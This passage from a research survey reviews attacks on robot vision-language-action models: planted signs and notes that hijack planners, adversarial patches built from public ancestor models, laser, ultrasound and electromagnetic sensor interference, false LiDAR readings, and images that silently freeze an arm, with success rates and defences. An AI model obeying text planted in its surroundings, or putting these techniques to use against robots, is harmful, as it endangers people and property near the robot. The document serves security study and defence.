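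This is evidence that text in an image can disrupt a VLA, but only weak evidence that a sign can command one. The researchers inserted the text digitally, so it did not have to stay legible despite distance, glare or a moving camera. A drop in performance could also come from the change to the picture rather than the meaning of the words. Comparing each overlay with meaningless text of the same size would help separate the two. The text attacks mentioned earlier that could reach a VLA's full range of actions do not show that a sign could do the same, because they arrived through the instruction channel.

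A demonstration by VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, comes closer to showing that a sign can control a VLA. *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, an article in the Taiwanese outlet iThome (2026), describes a robot dog at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference running a VLA that VicOne had trained. The dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape when it saw one of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a conference flyer with bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch.

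VicOne chose the robot's training, its responses and the flyer. The report gives no success rate and mentions no trial with a blank or harmless flyer, which would have tested whether covering part of the picture was enough to change the response. The demonstration shows that a VLA can be built with this weakness, but not how common the weakness is in VLAs that other companies sell.

In a robot that combines a planner with a VLA, a sign can cause the wrong action by changing only the planner's request. The VLA will then carry out that request as it normally would.

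### Filtering text and checking plans

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with adding an instruction to ignore text in the scene, and with calling the same model a second time to check the plan against the original command. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
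|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore scene text | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Masking all text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the defences reduced performance when the note was harmless, but sorting plastic fruit requires no reading. The same masking would hide medicine labels, shelf numbers and wet-floor warnings. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers directing traffic with handheld signs, which autonomous vehicles already struggle to follow.

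Telling a model to ignore text is also less reliable than the sorting results suggest. In Li and Chen's virtual scenes, it reduced the attack success rate from 63–65% to 43–49%. A detector that asked the model to flag any image containing instructions missed every attack and wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean images. Checking that the object looked consistent from several viewpoints still left the success rate at about 50%. This is unsurprising, because a real whiteboard would pass any check that it is physically present.

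General safety filters also failed to stop many attacks that used harmful signs. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against Qwen3Guard and 65% against SAP, another defence, compared with 75% without either.

### Limiting what a sign may change

Liu and colleagues argue that the system should record where each piece of information came from and what it is allowed to influence. In the sorting task, the robot could learn from a note that a basket is broken, but only the operator could change which basket the fruit belongs in. They propose this as future research, so how well it would work on real robots is still an open question.

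A camera image can show that words came from the scene but not who put them there. Burbano and colleagues say that authentication suits closed settings with known, trusted people, such as a household, but breaks down on public streets and in disaster zones. A warehouse could register its own signs and have its robots disregard all others, but a delivery robot has to deal with signs from councils, builders and shopkeepers unknown to its operator.

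Once a planner has read a note, nothing in the resulting plan marks which steps came from the note, so a separate component has to compare the plan with the original request. In the sorting experiment, this second check received the same photograph, including the note. On Gemini, the attacks that still succeeded were concentrated among notes that imitated safety or calibration notices. A checker given only the command and the plan could not read the note, but it also could not tell whether the basket really was broken.

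Physical safety limits don't solve this either, because a hijacked robot may deliver a parcel to the wrong room without coming near a collision limit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses hijacked missions that break no safety rule, and assumes that an attacker may fully control both the planner and the untrusted context it reads.

A maker could let signs restrict the robot but never give it new goals. This rule would block a sign that tells an idle robot to smash a vase, while a notice closing a corridor would still work. However, false restrictions would work too. In the sorting study, a note that ruled out the correct basket was among the most effective, succeeding 67% of the time on average across the three models. Under this rule, the robot would stop or ask for help instead of using the wrong basket, which is safer but still leaves the job undone.

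Li and colleagues found that signs worded to obstruct legitimate tasks cut the share of those tasks that Qwen3-VL planned successfully from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's share from 53% to 13%. The trade-off resembles the one Steinberg and Gal found with spoken warnings, where distrusting all sound prevented many false stops but also made the models ignore warnings of real hazards.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether models ignore helpful signs and follow misleading ones. Their dataset pairs the two kinds of sign, because the same words can guide a vehicle around a roadblock or off a cliff. The seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often made little use of signs in their decisions. Models with stronger spatial perception gave more weight to malicious signs than to helpful ones. Six existing defences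 discarded many of the useful signs.

Their own defence separates perception from decision-making and assesses how reliable each visual cue is. It preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and reduced the success of misleading ones to about 3%. These are good results, but their value depends on how often a robot encounters each kind of sign. If a robot passed 1,000 genuine safety signs for every malicious one, a 5% loss would mean ignoring 50 genuine signs for each attack blocked.

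The defence also has to judge a sign by its content and setting, since it has no record of who wrote it. One of the helpful signs in the dataset warns that a microwave is out of use. If someone put the same notice on a working microwave, the robot would see the same thing. To tell the two apart, the robot would need another source of information, such as a maintenance record or a person to ask.

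## Interference with cameras and other sensors

An attacker can redirect a robot with a sign that the robot reads correctly. An attacker can also make the robot misread the scene, or stop it from seeing or hearing. Papers often group these attacks together, although they require different kinds of access.

Altering pixels after the camera has captured them requires write access to the software or network that carries the image. A supplier or network intruder might have that access, but a passer-by would not. Any bystander can place an object where the camera will see it. Sending light, sound or radio energy at a sensor requires the right equipment, a position within range and often a clear line to the sensor. It does not require an account or password, even when the signal is electromagnetic, because the interference acts on the sensor's electronics and bypasses the robot's wireless login.

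Experiments often mix these categories, because researchers who study objects in view usually simulate them by pasting a pattern into the image, which is pixel access. The kind of access is also a poor guide to what the attacker must know. *See No Evil* (2025) studies systems that track objects described in words, and considers attackers who use sound to blur the camera's picture or electromagnetic signals to add noise to it. These attackers work from outside the system, but the paper assumes they know everything about the tracking model and can predict how the camera will respond.

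### Patches and what their makers need to know

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a model misread an image. Like a sign, a patch is easy to put in place. But designing one that works usually requires testing many patterns on a model, so the attacker's chances of success depend heavily on which model they can use.

Four studies attacked OpenVLA, an open research model for robot arms, on the LIBERO benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, with different levels of access to the model. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) used all of the model's parameters. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) used only the parameters of the encoders, chiefly the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for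 the rest of the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also tested an attacker who can submit images and instructions but sees only the actions that come back. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made its patches without OpenVLA, using Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model from which OpenVLA was built.

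The table shows the percentage of tasks that OpenVLA failed, averaged over LIBERO's four task groups. The meaningless patch was random noise, except in Han and colleagues' study, where it was an ordinary picture.

| Study | What the attacker uses | No patch | Meaningless patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All parameters | 23.5 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | Encoder parameters | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
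| Han and colleagues | Action outputs | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | The public ancestor model | 31.3 | 51.0 | 66.8 |

Any patch can distract the model or cover something it needs to see, so the fairest baseline for an adversarial patch is a meaningless one. Measured against that baseline, the attacker's gain is about 72 percentage points with full knowledge of the model, and falls to 53, 47 and 16 as the attacker's access decreases. The studies placed their patches differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

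**Full knowledge.** Wang and colleagues also tested their attack on a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera. Across 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulation, it succeeded in just over 43%, compared with 100% in simulation. They label some of their other simulation results "physical" as well. For those, they made the patches with a model trained on real-world recordings, then tested them on simulated tasks. Han and colleagues use the label in the same way.

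**The vision encoder.** Xu and colleagues' attack requires the vision encoder that the robot uses, but they call it model-agnostic because it needs no knowledge of the rest of the model or of the robot. A public copy of the encoder might work just as well if the robot's developers left the encoder unchanged or adjusted it only lightly, which is typical according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that a public copy is less effective against OpenVLA. When they ran an adapted version of the attack on the encoder's public ancestor, OpenVLA still completed 46.2% of its tasks, only slightly fewer than the 49.0% it completed with random noise in view.

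In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker's view to the first 10 to 40 frames of a run that could last 220 to 520 steps. The patch then stayed in place for the rest of the run. Depending on the group of tasks, the attack succeeded in 72% to 90% of runs with 40 frames and 33% to 83% with 10. According to the paper, the patches also reduced task success on physical robots.

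This attacker sees less of the run but still uses information from inside the model, including which parts of the image the model attends to. In a real workplace, someone would have to make and place the patch while the robot was partway through the job, or wait for the robot to repeat the job in the same scene.

Han and colleagues' attack used 204,800 queries for each patch by default. A bystander could not make those queries, but a customer with a copy of the same model could. An account holder could too, if the service accepted arbitrary images and returned raw actions. A provider could make the attack harder by limiting or monitoring queries.

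The method produces patches that look like ordinary pictures, so staff may be less likely to remove them. In a physical test, a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. It stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, carried on when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch made the arm stop, but the paper gives no success rate for the real arm.

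It takes less effort to make the patch on one VLA and hope that it works on another. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a single patch to work on unfamiliar VLAs. When Han and colleagues tried that method on π0-FAST, the model failed 26.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.8% with an ordinary picture in view. Their own query-based patches made π0-FAST fail every time.

### Closed models with public ancestors

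A company may keep its VLA's parameters private but have built it from a vision-language model that anyone can download. Pang and colleagues expected much of how the original model processes images to survive training on robot data, because that data is much smaller and narrower than the data behind the original model. If so, an attacker could test attacks on the public model without sending the company any queries that it might notice.

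The results support this for two VLAs. The same ancestor-based attack cut the success rate of UniVLA, another descendant of Prismatic-7B, from 93.1% to 46.0%, while random noise cut it to 67.6%. Knowing the robot's tasks in advance made almost no difference to the attack on OpenVLA, whose success rate was 33.2% with patches made from images of those tasks and 32.9% with patches made from a different dataset.

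Choosing the right ancestor mattered much more. OpenVLA succeeded 43.8% of the time against patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different vision encoder. Patches made on PaliGemma, which shares neither, worked no better than noise. A company can therefore gain some protection by concealing the ancestor, if nobody can work out what it is. It can also avoid having one, as Figure did with Helix 2.5.

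The attack also failed on π0.5, even though the patches came from its true ancestor. π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with the patches and 94.6% with noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because training changed a large share of the ancestor's parameters, and because π0.5 refines its actions over several steps, which may smooth out a disturbance. They did not test these explanations separately.

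The second explanation cannot describe a general protection against patches, because an earlier model, π0, generates actions in a similar way and was still vulnerable. Xu and colleagues raised its failure rate from about 15% to 46% when they had access to its encoder. The π0.5 result is better evidence that this route of attack was blocked than that the model resists patches.

These studies attacked open research models, which researchers could run as often as they liked, not the models in NEO, Gemini Robotics or Figure's humanoids. Pang and colleagues used no physical robots. Most of the measurements count unfinished tasks without distinguishing an arm that froze from one that strayed, so they reveal little about the chance of injury. The results undermine the argument that a closed model is safe because nobody outside the company has its parameters, but they do not establish how often a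 patch would work on any commercial robot.

### Distance, angle and extra cameras

A patch has to work from wherever the robot's camera is. The share of the image it fills falls roughly with the square of distance, so a patch that fills 5% of the image from one metre fills about 1.25% from two. In simulations by Han and colleagues, where the attacker had full knowledge of OpenVLA, patches covering 5% of the image caused failure 99% of the time and those covering 2% did so 77% of the time. At 1% or less, the effect was modest. A patch that works well from one metre could therefore be much less effective from two.

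A flat patch also becomes a thin sliver when the robot looks at it from the side. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, avoided this by wrapping the pattern around a sphere with a radius of 3 cm. They designed the pattern in simulation from the outputs of two VLAs, π0 and RDT, without access to the models' internals. Placed in the workspace, the sphere reduced average success by 40 percentage points for π0 and 32 for RDT.

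The team then 3D-printed the sphere and put it near a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%. This is some of the strongest physical evidence for an attack of this kind, since it covers two models and several tasks. However, the baseline was a workspace with no sphere, so a plain ball of the same size might have caused part of the drop, as the meaningless patches did in the OpenVLA tests.

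The robot had one overhead camera and two on its wrists. In simulation, the sphere's effect depended on how many of these cameras could see it.

| Cameras that could see the sphere | Fall in π0's success (percentage points) | Fall in RDT's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Two | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| One | 18.6 | 15.8 |

Extra cameras help when the attacker's object is outside their view. Wrist cameras may be a weak backup, because the sphere did more damage when it was visible only to them than when it was visible only to the overhead camera. A larger sphere of 5 cm radius did less damage because it often extended out of the frame as the arms moved.

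Xu and colleagues also found that models with several cameras were harder to attack. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with a wrist camera, failed about 65% of its tasks under their attack, and π0 failed 46%. But they gave each camera its own patch, which would be hard to do in a real room, where both cameras might see the same patch. The models also differ in more than their number of cameras. Xu's and Wang's teams both noticed that their patches resembled parts of a robot arm. Xu's team suggests that the encoders had become too sensitive to the arm because it appears in nearly every training image. π0's early training included wrist views, which may have made it less dependent on the arm's shape.

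Poor or changing light could spoil a patch's colours, but it can also make the robot's task harder. In Yang and colleagues' difficult setting, which randomised lighting and materials and added clutter, both models succeeded about a third of the time without the sphere and about 2% of the time with it. The test changed all of these at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of light, but the results give no reason to rely on such conditions for protection.

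### Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested attacks that send signals at the sensors of a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down somewhere else. They ran each combination of attack and model ten times, and the table gives the number of successful runs.

| Interference | What the robot received | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
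|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal input | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | Washed-out image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | False shapes over the scene | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | Bands of false colour | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Parts of different frames joined together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser colour strips | Coloured bands | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
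| Ultrasound at the camera | Blurred image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise at the microphone | No usable instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden voice command | An extra order not to move | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish a score of one from a score of three, but a fall from ten to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The failures included dropped objects, collisions, grasping the wrong item and erratic movement. An attacker can also switch a signal off afterwards, leaving no physical evidence on the table.

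For several camera attacks, success rates were far higher in simulation than on the real robot, although Lu and colleagues describe a strong alignment between their simulations and the real results. Under the strongest simulated projection, π0 completed about 91% of its tasks, but on the real arm it completed only one run in ten. OpenVLA-OFT completed about 96% under the strongest simulated electromagnetic colour strips and none in reality. The team had adapted the real models with only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them more fragile, or the real interference may have been more severe than the simulated version. In either case, a robot that passes a simulated test of this kind could still fail the physical one.

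The voice results also depended on how much each model relied on instructions. OpenVLA-OFT often completed the task with no usable instruction, probably because the scene made the task obvious, but a hidden command not to move made it fail every time. π0 could not work without an instruction, but it almost always ignored the hidden command. That made π0 hard to mislead in this test, though a model that ignores a late command might also ignore an operator's correction.

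The study assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the type of sensor, but the team chose the strength of its signals by testing them in simulation on the same families of models. Some of the attacks also require the target to have particular hardware. The blur attack, for example, disturbs the motion sensor in a camera with image stabilisation, so a camera without that feature would not respond in the same way. A bystander could bring the equipment to a robot, but would be more likely to succeed after finding out which camera the robot uses.

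*Phantom Menace* counts a picture projected onto the surroundings as a sensor attack. *GhostImage* (2020), an older study of light-based attacks on cameras, classes light on an object as a physical attack and puts interference with perception itself in a separate category. The distinction affects where a defender should look, because someone can project an image onto a wall without a clear line of sight to the lens, while an attack aimed at the lens may leave the room looking normal to the people in it.

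### LiDAR and positioning signals

Some robots also use LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *GhostImage* describes LiDAR as considerably easier to attack than a camera, because the attacker can send false pulses into the sensor without covering up the real object. These pulses could make open floor look blocked or make an obstacle appear at the wrong distance. The assessment dates from 2020 and concerns the sensor, so it does not show how a current robot would respond to the false reading. A robot that compares LiDAR with cameras might detect the conflict, but it would then need a rule for choosing which sensor to rely on.

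If a drone or delivery robot relies on satellite positioning, someone nearby could use radio to drown out the satellites' weak signals or imitate them, without logging in to the robot. A robot that loses the signal can stop or fall back on other sensors, but one that receives a convincing false position may follow the wrong route without detecting the error. Indoor robots often work out their position from camera images instead, and the 2026 study of partial views cites earlier research in which patches disrupted that process. *Phantom Menace* covers only cameras and microphones, so its success rates can't be assumed to hold for LiDAR or positioning.

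### Training models on corrupted images

Developers can train a model on examples of the interference they expect. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to produce similar outputs with and without a patch. The failure rate fell from 100% to about 66% under their own attack, and from about 97% to 78% under Wang and colleagues' most damaging patches. Retraining raised the failure rate without a patch by less than two percentage points, but an arm that fails two tasks in three is still unusable while the patch is there.

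Lu and colleagues trained their models on all six camera attacks, then retested them in simulation with the attacks at medium strength. OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks rose from zero to 66.6% under ultrasound blur, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% under electromagnetic truncation, perhaps because training cannot restore parts of an image that never arrive. The models had seen each kind of interference in training, so these results provide little evidence about how they would handle a new kind.

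Protecting the camera may also leave other inputs as vulnerable as before. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* tested 17 kinds of disturbance to actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. Existing models built to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to the non-visual kinds.

### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Cars that read traffic signs are a useful comparison because people already buy them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined attacks on commercial systems, since earlier work had generally tested only academic models. Commercial systems differ from those models partly because they use what the paper terms spatial memorisation, which means they keep a detected sign in memory even if later images no longer show it clearly.

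If a system remembers every sign it detects, hiding a real sign is harder than creating a false one. Suppose an attack fools the detector with probability p in each of n frames, independently. The attack hides a real sign with probability pⁿ, because it has to work in every frame, but creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because it has to work only once.

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

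If errors were independent across 20 frames, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame would keep it hidden throughout only about 12% of the time. An attack with just a 10% chance of creating a false sign in each frame would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, and the true gap may be smaller or larger. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of attack could reach at least 93.8 percentage points, and that success rates measured on the model alone could differ by about 50 points from those for the whole system.

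Academic results may therefore overstate or understate the danger to a product, depending on what the attacker wants. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that keeps a map of obstacles. A patch that briefly hides a chair might have no effect if the robot has already mapped the chair, but a single false detection could block a corridor until the robot clears its map. A VLA that acts only on the latest image lacks this protection, but it also doesn't retain false detections.

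### Feedback that corrects or enlarges an error

A robot that looks again after each movement can often recover from a brief disturbance, as the Franka arm did when the researchers removed the patch. A patch that stays in view also distorts the corrections. If the patch shifted every movement one millimetre to the left, 200 movements could leave the gripper 20 cm off course, unless other information revealed the error.

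The arm's own movement can make an attack's effects worse. In some of Wang and colleagues' simulated runs where the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the gripper strayed out of the camera's view, so the model could no longer use the image to bring it back. If a model outputs actions in chunks, a flash of light that spoils one image could also affect every movement in the chunk that follows.

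An adversarial patch isn't always more useful to an attacker on longer tasks, even though errors have more time to build up. Pang and colleagues' patch cut OpenVLA's success by 27 percentage points more than noise did on tasks that depend on precise locations, but by only 8 points more on long tasks. OpenVLA already failed about half of the long tasks without any patch, and noise alone raised the failure rate to nearly four in five.

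Joint sensors could help a robot detect that its arm is not where it appears in the camera image, since an adversarial patch on the table does not change the arm's joint angles. This check works only if the attacker cannot also alter the joint readings.

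## Robot state and action outputs

A robot's state includes its joint positions, how far its gripper is open, its place on a map and the objects it has recorded nearby. Joint sensors and the robot's software produce most of this information, and the model and control software produce the actions. An outsider usually has to influence the state and the actions through another channel, such as the camera or the microphone. To change them directly, an attacker needs access to the robot's software or to the network that carries its messages. Maps are a partial exception, because an account holder may be able to edit one in an app, and a bystander who leaves a trolley in a corridor changes what the robot records there.

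Counts of published attacks don't always show which channel the attacker controlled. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 58 attack records involved the action interface and only four involved state. But the 29 include RoboPAIR and BadRobot, in which the attacker gave instructions that later affected the robot's actions.

### How joint readings reach the model

A false joint reading can mislead a VLA only if the model takes joint readings as input. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes three ways that models do this. π0.5 receives the robot's state as text in the prompt, OpenVLA-OFT receives it as numbers alongside the language input, and GR00T N1 passes it directly to the part of the model that generates actions. The original OpenVLA takes only an image and an instruction, so a false reading could mislead the robot's controller but not the model.

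The paper also cites research in which models relied so heavily on state that they carried on as if a task were going well even though the camera showed it had failed. In such a model, a false joint reading might do more damage than a corrupted image.

An outsider can sometimes confuse a model about its own body without altering the joint readings. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes patches designed to look like the joints and grippers of a robot arm. Earlier patches had developed this resemblance by accident. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) bases a defence on checking the camera image against the joint readings, which could expose such a patch.

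### Tokens, flow matching and chunks

Some VLAs choose each movement from a fixed list. An OpenVLA action has seven parts: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each part into 256 bins, gives each bin its own action token, and chooses one token for each part. With eight bins, a range from −2 cm to +2 cm would have bins 0.5 cm wide. A movement of +0.6 cm would fall in the bin from 0.5 to 1.0 cm, and the software would decode that bin's token as its middle value, +0.75 cm. With 256 bins, each would be about 0.16 mm wide.

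Because the list of tokens is fixed, an attacker who knows the model can try to make one chosen token more likely than the others. Methods for making a chatbot produce a chosen word need little change to do this. The bins also limit the size of each step. In the example, one token could move the gripper at most 2 cm, but 50 tokens could move it about a metre.

π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which produces continuous values. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a movement. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, write each round as:

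aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + Δτ · v(aₖ, τₖ, c)

Here a is the unfinished action, v is the change the network outputs, Δτ is the step size and τₖ is how far the process has progressed. The context c holds the image, the instruction and the robot's state. Suppose one number in the action starts at 0.9 and the network outputs −0.5 for it in each of five rounds. With a step size of 0.2, each round subtracts 0.1, so the number ends at 0.4.

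Flow matching produces no tokens for an attacker to select, so the attacker has to push the output numbers away from the correct movement. *DRIFT* (2026) suggests this is a likely reason that attacks designed for token-based VLAs do not transfer directly. But the image influences every round of flow matching, which gives an attacker with full access to the model a chance to interfere in each one.

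Action chunks can hold tokens or continuous values. *SilentDrift* (2026), which hides a backdoor in chunks, points out that an error early in a chunk carries through the rest without visual correction. The robot can look again sooner by executing only part of the chunk. At 50 actions a second, a robot that predicted 50 actions would look again after a full second if it executed them all, but after a tenth of a second if it executed only five. According to *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), developers usually set the number of actions to execute by hand.

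Having a robot observe and replan sooner does not guarantee that it recovers from an action error. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) introduced small action errors and compared letting the rest of the action chunk run with having the model replan. Neither reliably shrank the error.

Some robots blend successive plans. *PACE* (2026) describes how ACT, an early chunking method, smooths overlapping predictions by averaging them. This would weaken the effect of one bad prediction, but it would linger in the average after the attack had stopped.

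### Text added to an instruction

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) developed the text attacks that could reach a VLA's full range of actions. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as the first text attack designed for VLAs. The attacker adds specially chosen text to an instruction so that the VLA produces particular wrong actions. Finding that text requires white-box access to a model, though Jones and colleagues also tried text made on one model against others.

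The attacker must also be able to write to the instruction channel. A bystander would struggle to say such strings clearly enough for speech recognition to transcribe them exactly. A user could type them, but can already ask for most actions in plain words. The attack would be more useful to someone who had compromised the app or service that passes typed instructions to the robot.

Yan and colleagues ran the same kind of search against OpenVLA in simulation, and the model failed 79.2% of its tasks. In the patch studies, it failed roughly a quarter of its tasks without any attack. Versions of the search restricted to meaningful rewording caused failure rates of 39.9% to 74.1%. Adding meaningless characters, which required no knowledge of the model, made it fail 82.3% of its tasks, so an attacker who only wants the robot to fail gains nothing from the optimised text. White-box access matters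 for causing a particular movement, which these failure rates do not measure.

### The same attacks on three tokenizers

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three VLAs that encode actions differently. OpenVLA uses simple bins, SpatialVLA uses an adaptive grid, and π0-FAST uses a tokenizer that compresses sequences of actions. The table gives average success rates (%) in simulation. The three patches come from the 2024 study by Wang, Han and colleagues.

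| Attack | What counted as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that maximises action error | Task failed | 100 | 39.5 | Not tested |
| Patch that shifts the gripper's position | Task failed | 94.2 | 43.6 | Not tested |
| Patch aimed at a chosen action | Task failed | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| Optimised text from the 2025 study | Arm stayed still | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
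| Basic pixel changes | Arm stayed still | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| FreezeVLA pixel changes | Arm stayed still | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

The first two patches depend on bins, so they could not run on π0-FAST. *AttackVLA* attributes the differences between models to their tokenizers. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training and image processing.

The low scores for π0-FAST are weak evidence that it resists attack. Han and colleagues made query-based patches for that model, and these made it fail every time. The text attack scored zero because the text never froze the arm, but the test did not count other wrong movements. The 24.8% failure rate under the patch attack may be close to normal, because π0-FAST failed 20.8% of tasks in Han and colleagues' tests with an ordinary picture in view.

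A similar problem affects the result on a real Franka arm, where π0-FAST failed 42.5% of the time with a printed patch. On the same arm, a backdoored version of the model failed 40% of ordinary tasks when its trigger was absent, so the patch may have added very little to the failure rate.

The comparison found that most earlier attacks either made the robot fail in an unplanned way or stopped it moving. Steering a robot through a whole task is harder because the attacker must produce the right action at every step, while a single spoiled grasp can ruin a task. If an attacker could control each of 200 steps with 99% reliability, and the errors were independent, the whole sequence would go as planned about 13% of the time. The team's own method for steering a robot through a long sequence is a backdoor, which requires access to the training data.

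### Images that freeze the arm

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, studied how altered camera images could stop a VLA from moving. Their attacker knows everything about the model and can change the image, but cannot see or change the user's instruction. The attack changed each pixel by at most four of its 255 brightness levels and froze the three models in 76.2% of cases on average. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked with changes of one level, but worked more than 95% of the time with changes of eight.

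All of this took place in simulation. On a real robot, the attacker would need write access to the camera's image stream.

An attack that freezes a robot arm is stable because the arm's cameras keep the same view, whereas movement changes the view and can spoil the altered image. Staff may think the robot has finished or is waiting for work. A monitor that checks only for dangerous movements would miss the attack, so the operator would need a separate alarm for tasks that stop making progress.

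The action format gives this attacker a simple target. OpenVLA has a token that means "do nothing", and SpatialVLA has one that ends a sequence of actions. *FreezeVLA* calls its third model π0 but says the model also uses an end token. *AttackVLA* lists identical scores under π0-FAST, so the model was probably that token-based version. The results therefore give little evidence about whether flow-matching models can be frozen in the same way.

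### Pixel changes against π0.5

Patches that Pang and colleagues made using π0.5's public predecessor had almost no effect on π0.5. Pan and colleagues tested π0.5 against a much stronger attacker, who had all of its parameters and could alter every camera image. On their main simulated task, changes of at most three brightness levels cut success by 98 percentage points. Random noise of the same strength had no effect.

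With changes of one level, the attack lowered the success rate by 38 points when it targeted every round of flow matching and by 17 points when it targeted only the finished actions. This supports the idea that the intermediate rounds help an attacker who can see inside the model.

The effect varied greatly between tasks. On two other tasks, the stronger version cut success by 35 and 47 points with two-level changes, but by only 2 and 5 points with one-level changes.

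The robot replanned after every five actions, but this gave little protection because the attack calculated a new image change each time. A simulator can pause during each calculation, whereas an attacker facing a real robot would have to finish it and alter the live video before the next plan. Pan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to this one model and warn that the size of the change in its commands does not measure physical harm.

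### Commands that the arm carries out badly

A robot does not always move as its model commands. An arm that is almost straight can barely reach any farther, and its motors may be weak in some directions. In *ExecGap*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed patches that push a model towards commands the arm will carry out poorly from its current position. They printed the patches and placed them on a tabletop in front of two real robots. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 trials.

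| Robot | Model | Success without patch (%) | Success with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova Jaco2 | OpenVLA | 64 | 28 |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | OpenVLA | 74 | 36 |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | π0 | 86 | 48 |

To make the patch, the attacker needed the model's parameters, information about the robot's state, mechanical data about the arm and recordings of successful tasks.

The real-robot tests did not include a meaningless patch for comparison. In simulation, random patches reduced success by 2 to 8 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, so the mere presence of a patch probably explains only a small part of the 36-to-38-point drops on the real arms. The ROKAE robot also had a wrist camera, which did not prevent the attack.

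The benefit of targeting weak movements is less clear, because older patches caused about as many failures in simulation. On one group of tasks, the average angle between π0's commands and the arm's movements was 11.9° without a patch, 27° to 29° with older patches and 30.4° with the new one. A monitor could look for that mismatch, since commands of ordinary size may pass a simple limit on command size, but Tang and colleagues did not test any defences.

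### False LiDAR readings in a language model's prompt

The camera attacks above do not falsify the robot's state readings. *RIPA* uses a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2 to show how state itself can become an input channel. A language model chooses the robot's next action from a short list. The model receives text from the camera and transcribed speech in its task message. For LiDAR readings, software divides them into eight directions, describes each as clear or close, and puts the description in the system prompt.

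Misleading text in the task message succeeded in 83.5% of runs on average across five models, but the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the wording. On one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each spoken version succeeded in at least 29 of 30 runs, even when speech recognition garbled the sentence structure.

The LiDAR test used three kinds of false reading, with 30 runs each on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the attack succeeded in all 90 runs. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn, and false obstacles on every side made it stop. It also stopped when the readings showed a clear path ahead but obstacles everywhere else.

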